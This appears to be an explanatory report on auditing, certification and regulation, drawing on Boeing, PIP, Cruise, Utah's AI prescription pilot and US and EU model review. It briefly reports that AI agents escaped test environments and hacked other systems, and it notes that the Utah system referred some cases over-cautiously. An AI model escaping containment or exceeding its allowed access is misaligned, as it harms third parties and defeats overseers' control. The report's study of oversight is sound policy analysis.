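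### Who pays factory auditors, and who they are

Large clothing, toy and electronics brands send auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The brand pays for some audits and the supplier pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, uses this variation to study 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. It compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the results.

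| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team included both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The team's best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more, where the average audit found 6.5 |
| The visit was unannounced | No significant difference |

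The effect of payment is smaller than the falsification in Gujarat might suggest. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit, and usually decided who paid, so a supplier who paid for an audit still had little control over it. The auditors also all worked for the same company, which had a reputation to protect with the brands.

The researchers had no back-checks, so they could count only the violations that auditors wrote down. A team that recorded more may have been more thorough or just fussier. The result on unannounced visits is also less negative than it looks, because the best estimate was that such visits found about 3% more violations, though the data were too noisy to rule out no effect.

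### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft model in the United States, but it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Boeing paid their salaries, but they were supposed to represent the FAA. The practice has a reasonable basis, because Boeing's engineers know a new Boeing aircraft better than anyone outside the company does.

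The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

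On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain's maintenance log did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which killed 157 people.

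Boeing had information about MCAS that could have changed the FAA's decision. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, and that none of them reported it to the agency.

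Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. The original version could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final version by 2.5 degrees, including at low speed. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements did not. In 2016 a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

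Boeing had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It was selling the MAX as a plane that 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

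The employees who represented the FAA were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as proof that the rules needed fixing.

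Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In January 2020, an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation. The defence has some merit, since the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer. But people inside Boeing knew about the danger, and the arrangement gave them no clear duty to tell the FAA and little protection if they did.

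Congress addressed this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed the rules in several ways.

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without the pilot's input, and about changes to them.
- The FAA can't delegate its final check of a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
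- The FAA approves each new employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf, and provides advisers whom those employees can contact directly.
- A manager who interferes with their work breaks the law.

These rules closely match the failures in the MAX case, but nobody has tested them against the old ones. In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA could compare what the two groups find, which gives it a better chance than most regulators have to learn whether delegation makes inspectors more lenient.

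### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. For years it filled most of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had described to its certifier. A 2012 British government review found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

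European law required PIP to have its products certified by a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has approved for the task. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. In 1997, PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design documents and its quality system (its written procedures for making implants consistently). It visited the factory eight times over about a decade and announced each visit in advance.

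PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. The records they showed the inspectors described the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant from the production line. It has always maintained that its job was to assess PIP's quality system and that PIP deceived it.

The American medical regulator had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000, because the company wanted to sell implants filled with salt water in the United States, and had sent PIP a warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The fraud continued in Europe until March 2010, when surgeons' reports of frequent ruptures led French inspectors to the factory, where they found the unapproved silicone. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

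PIP went bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if the body has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages.

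National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, though in a separate 2020 case it accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 the Court of Appeal in Paris found the company negligent.

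An important issue in France was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making. The inspectors could have discovered this without opening any implants. A dishonest manufacturer can hide barrels for a day, but it is harder to fake years of invoices when the supplier keeps its own copies.

European rules have since become stricter. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits and compare a manufacturer's purchases of important materials with its output. The regulation now in force requires a surprise visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

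### Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests products for fire and electrical safety, is the usual example of private certification that works. It began in Chicago in 1894, when electric lighting was new and often started fires. Its founder, William Henry Merrill, had come to the city to inspect wiring for fire insurers at the 1893 world's fair, and insurers paid for his first laboratory. They wanted accurate results because a lenient test would have left them paying for more fires.

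The insurers' interest can't be the whole explanation for UL's success. By about 1917, UL could cover its costs with manufacturers' fees, so the insurers no longer had to subsidise it. UL has therefore had the same kind of paying customer as TÜV Rheinland for more than a century. The insurers may still have had a lasting influence, because they helped establish strict standards before UL relied on those fees.

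UL also has many thousands of customers, so it could withstand losing almost any one of them. But TÜV Rheinland could have withstood losing PIP just as well, and Arthur Andersen could have withstood losing Enron, so a wide customer base may help but clearly isn't enough.

A more convincing difference is in what the inspectors examine. UL tests the product itself for clear-cut failures, such as a toaster overheating. Since 1906 it has also sent inspectors, generally without notice, to the factories that use its label to check that they are still making what it tested. Local building inspectors and large retailers often insist on a recognised safety mark, so a manufacturer that fails the test can't easily sell without one.

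Even this system can fail if the certifier doesn't control the samples and the test. Federal Pacific Electric made circuit breakers for millions of American homes, and a breaker that doesn't trip can cause a fire. In 1980 Federal Pacific's new owner disclosed that the company had used deceptive practices to obtain UL's approval. UL had not discovered the deception on its own.

The evidence for UL's success is also weaker than its reputation. Electrical products have become much safer since 1894, but wiring codes, better materials and lawsuits contributed too, and nobody has compared similar places with and without UL's label. UL's incentives have also changed. Since the 1980s, American workplace rules have let other approved laboratories compete with it, and in 2024 its testing business sold shares to the public. The New York garages are a reason to watch how competition affects UL's standards.

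### Which safeguards have good evidence?

Only the Gujarat package has experimental support. The evidence for the other safeguards comes from observational studies or from single disasters.

| Safeguard | Evidence for it | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy, all together | The randomised experiment by Duflo and colleagues | Strong, for one industry over two years |
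| Pay for accuracy alone, or back-checks alone | Comparisons within the same data | Suggestive |
| Stopping inspectors from competing for customers | Car tests in New York and Sweden | Fairly strong, but not experimental |
| Having someone other than the inspected company pay | Short and colleagues | Moderate, with a small effect |
| Changing the auditor regularly | Short and colleagues; Chinese data on audit partners | Moderate, but Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reports |
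| Surprise visits alone | The PIP fraud | Weak, since Short and colleagues found no significant effect |
| Testing the product and checking purchases against output | The PIP fraud | Sensible but untested |
| A duty to disclose, and protection for employees who inspect their own company's work | The 737 MAX | Sensible but untested |

Untested measures can still be useful. Even without an experiment, it's clear that TÜV Rheinland would have had a better chance of catching PIP if it had cut open some implants. But Gujarat's original rules also seemed sensible, and auditors still invented their readings. Anyone copying the Gujarat experiment should probably copy all four changes, because dropping the most inconvenient one, which for most companies would be random assignment, might undo the benefit of the rest.

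Back-checks also need something a second person can measure soon afterwards. An engineering college can sample the same chimney ten days later, and a second assessor could revalue the same insurance claims, but few findings about the risk of losing control of an AI model could be checked this way.

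## Should a government regulator decide?

In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the factories the regulator was likely to punish. Outside assessors have to persuade a company to act on their findings, but the law can let a regulator demand records, refuse permission and stop the work. The insurer doesn't need a regulator's permission to let its claims agent pay small claims, but regulators already decide how much autonomy some other machines get, and several grant it in stages.

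### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits in sequence for self-driving cars. The first allows a company to test its cars on public roads with a safety driver behind the wheel. The second allows testing with no driver, and the third allows deployment, including commercial service.

California's DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts, as the law firm Sidley explains in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous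 Vehicles* (2026).

Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash supports only the conclusion that such crashes happen less than about once every 16,700 miles. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Sidley cites research that reached a similar conclusion, and notes that California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles. The requirement can still expose frequent problems, such as a car mishandling roadworks every few days, because 50,000 miles is about four years of driving for an average American.

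The DMV must therefore rely heavily on the safety case and on what it learns after issuing a permit. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and cannot move. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, or 24 if the officer saw a danger to others. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour through a "Preliminary Information Notice", according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

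The new rules also let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars can drive. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down may hesitate to do so over a moderate problem. With these limits, the DMV could keep a company's cars off the road in heavy rain while it investigates why they brake late on wet streets.

### The suspension of Cruise

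The DMV used its strongest power against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

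The legal grounds for the suspension included that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It makes sense to treat concealment as a separate ground, because otherwise a company might expect to gain by hiding a crash. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). In effect, the DMV had moved it back to the first stage.

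Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown officials the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation of the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the next month.

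The case shows that a regulator can withdraw autonomy quickly once it has the evidence, since this one acted 11 days after receiving the full video. But the most important evidence came from Cruise's own cameras, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the crash. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, because Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did not pass on a test result they knew about.

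### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is letting an AI system renew prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and the service started in January 2026.

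A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The system may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed, sets out three phases of review.

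| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the system has made it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% each month |

The trigger for the next phase is less clear. The agreement names several measures, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins. So Doctronic has to reach the required number of patients and then satisfy officials, who have not published a threshold.

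The numbers are also small for such a varied task. Even if there were no serious errors among the 250 patients in phase 1, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 1.2%. Those patients are spread over about 190 drugs, or little more than one patient per drug on average. The drugs range from vitamin supplements to blood thinners such as apixaban, for which a mistake can cause dangerous bleeding. Utah could instead let the system reach phase 3 for vitamins long before blood thinners.

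Utah published its first results after five months, as reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who thought the referral overly cautious in 31% of those cases. Overall, doctors disagreed with the system in about 15% of cases, slightly more than half of them because they thought it had been too cautious.

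Doctronic also had a second doctor review the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases where the system recommended renewal, at least one of the two doctors approved, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This figure was bound to be higher than 91%, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though Utah has since started an independent review.

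The state's regulators disagree about the pilot. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that officials had gone ahead without consulting them, and warned that patients who renew medicines without a proper assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They added that the board's role was advisory, but they have since set up a joint working group with it.

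By August the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors would check only 10% of cases in phase 2, though the agreement requires them to check every case. The office can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may be a real change or a mistake in the article. If the figure is right, doctors would check about 100 of the next 1,000 patients' cases, and an error could reach any of the other 900 patients unchecked.

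Utah has meanwhile let other companies' systems do more. In October it approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of review by doctors, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two further pilots, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Utah approved the acne pilot before its first pilot had shown publicly that doctors could safely stop reviewing each renewal in advance, though acne may be a good place to start.

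### Planned changes to medical devices

California and Utah decide when a system may do more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that change after approval. A company normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but developers may want to retrain an AI model several times a year, and a full review each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on such approvals for AI devices.

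The company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan has three parts.

1. A description of each change the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing the changes, including the data, the retraining method and the results that a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control the risks.

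Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if each new version catches at least 95% of the strokes in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the old version. Under the plan, the company can release only versions that pass to hospitals, and those versions don't need another FDA review.

The device must stay within its intended use. A plan could cover updates that make the stroke software more accurate, but letting the software order treatment without a doctor would normally require a new application. So the FDA approves improvements in capability in advance but reviews most increases in autonomy separately.

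The plan works only if its tests are good. The protocol should limit repeated attempts or require fresh data, so that a company can't keep retraining until one version passes by luck. The company also has to control changes to its software. If the software relies on another developer's general-purpose model, an unannounced update to that model could fall outside the plan.

This approach would suit the insurer's claims agent. The insurer could agree in advance that any new model version must handle a fixed number of recent claims correctly to keep the $1,000 limit, and that raising the limit to $5,000 needs a new decision.

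It is unclear whether the FDA should also have reviewed Doctronic's system. The company considers the system part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

### Voluntary review in the United States

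General-purpose AI models are harder to regulate because one model can handle claims, write software and find security flaws. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them. The National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence (PPC Land, 2026).

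The government soon showed that it could stop a release anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department had banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. In the meantime, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-vetted organisations. The company said this process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

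Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that these events amount to licensing in practice. The argument depends on whether the government can force a developer that declines to take part to withdraw its model afterwards. If it can, a sensible developer will seek approval first, whatever the order calls the process. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same view by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

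The description fits well, although one forced withdrawal and one restricted release don't prove that the government will intervene every time. The arrangement also lacks some useful features of a licence. A company that applies for a driverless car permit in California knows what to submit and which rules the DMV will apply, and can request a hearing if the DMV suspends the permit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American system "arbitrary" and says the government acts after the fact, but agrees with Anthropic that governments should be able to block unsafe releases.

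The legal basis is also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that export law is a poor fit, partly because the Commerce Department has said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The department could have tried listing the models as controlled items instead, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights. A related article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully require a licence without authority from Congress.

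### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission does not license models before release, so a developer can put one on sale and face an investigation later.

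Anthropic and OpenAI may be the first companies on which the Commission uses these powers. Both had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

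Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover these incidents, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. But the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that hacks a real company has affected the real world.

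The companies could reply that they never meant to run a real-world test. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which poorly describes an agent escaping by accident. The Commission has a stronger argument if the company was already selling the model, since the exemption covers only work done before release. It could also argue that a developer selling a powerful model must manage that model's risks throughout its life, including during further tests.

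If the exemption is read broadly, European regulators will have little say over a model while its developer is testing it, which is when both companies lost control of their agents. The American order has a similar gap, because its 30-day review comes before release to outsiders, when the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

A regulator's access to a model can also depend on another government. In June the Commission reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model, according to people interviewed by CNBC and cited by PPC Land. The Commission now has the legal power to demand access, but that does not remove US restrictions.

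### Approving a model or approving a use

These regulators make different kinds of decision, and approval of a model says little about whether a particular use is safe.

| Regulator | What its decision covers | Main evidence | How it can intervene later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California DMV | One company's vehicles, at one stage of testing or service | Test miles and a safety case | Suspend the permit, or limit the fleet, place, speed or weather |
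| Utah's AI office | One company's renewals of listed drugs | Reviews by the company's doctors | Change or end the agreement |
| FDA | A device for an intended use, plus listed changes | The company's tests | Act against a company that departs from its plan |
| US government, for advanced models | A model before wider release | Classified tests of hacking ability | Has used export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
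| European Commission | A model already on the market | Company documents and the Commission's own evaluations | Restrict the model's sale, or fine the developer |

Approving uses works well when the harm depends on the job. The NSA might find that the model inside the insurer's agent poses no unusual hacking risk, but that finding wouldn't show whether the agent reads foreign invoices correctly. To protect claimants, a regulator would have to examine the agent with its tools, its spending limit and the real claims it handles.

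Approving uses of a model is less effective against hacking, because a criminal won't apply for permission to attack a hospital with it. The government has to act before the criminal can get the model. But Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, points out that a model that seems unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool when someone connects it to other software. Nguyen wants the government to evaluate the whole system, but warns that a broad definition of what to evaluate would overwhelm the few people able to do the work.

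An agent can need both kinds of decision. The insurer's model might need a check for dangerous abilities before anyone could buy it, and the agent might need a second check before it paid claims on its own. No regulator has enough staff to approve every change in settings, so the second check makes most sense for uses where a mistake could seriously injure someone or affect people who never agreed to take part.

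### Powers that other parties lack

The best reason to let a regulator decide is that it can compel a company to act against its wishes. METR has to negotiate with Anthropic over access and redactions, while California could demand the rest of Cruise's video and take the company's cars off the road. A regulator can also keep watching after granting permission.

Unlike a developer, a regulator also has no product to sell. Utah's officials told the medical board that the state had no interest in any company's financial success. But governments can want a company's business. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that it picked Utah partly for having the "most mature AI sandbox", the state's programme for waiving rules, and the company has also talked to regulators in Arizona. A company that can choose among 50 states has some of the same power over regulators that a bank has over rating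 agencies when it shops for a credit rating.

A study of American banks shows how much the choice of regulator can matter. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues could compare how both treated the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), they found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. They found no sign that state officials were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at banks. Concern for the local economy and differences in resources explained the difference better. State officials deciding how much autonomy to allow a local company's AI system might also worry about the local economy.

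### Expertise, delay and secrecy

Governments have few people who can evaluate advanced AI. The June order relies partly on the Tech Force, a federal programme to recruit technical staff. By late May, about five months after its launch, the programme had brought in 10 people, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Utah has five AI specialists overseeing the Doctronic pilot, but none is a doctor, ABC News reported. Officials say several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch.

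Regulators can also be slow. California proposed its new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2025 and finished them a year later, along with a 278-page explanation of the changes. Until then, companies could not test heavy driverless trucks on the state's roads, while the technology advanced significantly in Texas, according to Sidley. Whether the delay did more good than harm depends on whether the trucks are safer than human drivers. The consultation also gave critics a chance to find mistakes, which they did not have before Utah's pilot because officials arranged it without them.

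AI models change too quickly for a regulator to spend a year consulting on each one, but fast reviews have risks too. In an earlier draft of the June order, the administration asked for 90 days of access, then cut this to 30 after companies complained. Thirty days may be enough for a standard set of hacking tests, but it would be very little time to investigate an unexpected result, particularly if several developers submitted models in the same month.

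The American review is also secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to do so.

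Some details of the tests could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass, so there are good reasons to keep them classified. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can appeal. Utah published its agreement with Doctronic, so anyone can see that it has no pass marks, but outsiders can't check the American framework for a similar weakness.

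### Political pressure and capture

A regulator that can block a product could do so for reasons unrelated to safety. Transformer suspects that the withdrawal of Anthropic's models had more to do with the company's quarrel with the administration over military uses of Claude than with the models' risks. The James Madison Institute argues more generally that any administration able to block a developer's revenue could extract concessions, including on what models may say.

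The evidence for a political motive in June is only circumstantial. Anthropic was already suing the government over that quarrel, and in March a federal judge had blocked the Pentagon's penalty on the grounds that it was retaliation for the company's speech, according to PPC Land. But the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the government can tell how much each motive mattered. A rule that applied the same test to every developer would make political interference easier to detect.

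Companies can influence regulators too. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, often without bribery. Officials may rely on companies for information, spend most of their time with company staff, or hope to work for them later.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) presents evidence of this last mechanism among American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality. An AI regulator would make fewer and more visible decisions than a patent examiner, which could discourage favours. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they can pay far more than a government, so an official who wanted to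 stay in the field would have few other potential employers.

A licence can also help established companies by keeping out competitors. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that government vetting could become a "competitive moat" around them. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories raise a related concern that only the largest developers have seen the secret framework. A small company may be unable to afford months of uncertainty, even if its model is safe. California reduces this problem a little by matching the burden to the danger, requiring only 10,000 test miles at each stage for low-speed vehicles.

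### Blame and over-caution

A regulator gets blamed when something it approved hurts people, but rarely when a useful product arrives late. If Doctronic's system renews the wrong drug and a patient dies, the patient's family will know whom to blame. If Utah delays the system and someone who couldn't get an appointment runs out of blood-pressure pills and has a stroke, nobody is likely to connect the stroke with the delay. A regulator that wants to avoid criticism will therefore tend to wait too long.

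Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) tried to measure this tendency in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*. In a standard drug trial, the FDA accepts about a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated the chance that would minimise the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had few treatments, it was 24% to 28%, so the FDA's standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the standard was slightly too lenient.

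These figures depend on how the study valued different harms, but they suggest that a single standard can be too cautious for some patients and not cautious enough for others. The same applies to AI agents. An insurance regulator that required every agent to handle 300,000 claims without a failure would delay approval for small lost-luggage claims by years, and might still approve agents too readily for decisions about emergency medical care.

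A regulator is less likely to be too cautious if it grants permission in stages, because each decision carries less risk. It could let the insurer's agent pay claims of up to $200 for three months, recheck a random sample of the payments, and then decide whether to raise the limit to $1,000. If the agent did badly, the regulator would have to answer for a few hundred small mistakes and could withdraw the permission the same day.

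## Can governments license private certifiers?

A government with too few experts to test AI systems itself could license private firms it trusts to do the testing. It would set the standard that the systems must meet, recheck some of the firms' work, and revoke the licence of any firm that approved systems it should have rejected.

For example, an insurance regulator might require any AI agent that pays small claims on its own to get no more than one in 200 wrong. The insurer would hire a licensed certifier to test its agent. The certifier could choose its own tests, as long as the agents it approved met the regulator's standard.

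### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed this kind of arrangement for AI, which they call "regulatory markets". Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators that found cheaper or better ways to meet the government's standard, and being private, they could pay the salaries that AI experts command. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents these markets, along with registers of advanced models and of autonomous agents, as ways to build institutions that can keep producing rules as the technology changes.

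One objection is that certifiers would compete by being lenient, as New York's garages do when they test cars. Supporters reply that a lenient certifier would lose its licence. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants several licensed firms to compete and the government to revoke the licence of any firm whose work "does not hold up in the field".

That threat works only if someone discovers the bad work. Suppose a careful certifier approves agents that get one claim in 200 wrong, and a lenient one approves agents that get one in 50 wrong. If the regulator rechecks 1,000 payments from each group, it can expect to find about 5 errors in the first and 20 in the second, a large enough difference to act on.

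Suppose the regulator wants to prevent catastrophes, but a lenient certifier lets each of five developers run a 1% annual risk of causing one. The chance of no catastrophe in the first three years is still 86% (0.99¹⁵). The certifier's record would then look perfect, so the regulator would have to examine how the certifier tests models instead of waiting for results.

### The designs on offer

Three American states passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition, an advocacy group, advised legislators on some of the laws.

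- Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year.
- California is setting up a register of AI auditors and bans anyone who is not on it from selling or carrying out an AI audit. A second law asks a state agency to work out standards for them.
- Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors.

Massachusetts may go further with a state Senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, which describes the proposal.

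The most detailed licensing plan is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that circulated in the US House of Representatives in June. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license "independent verification organizations". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one to assess it twice a year.

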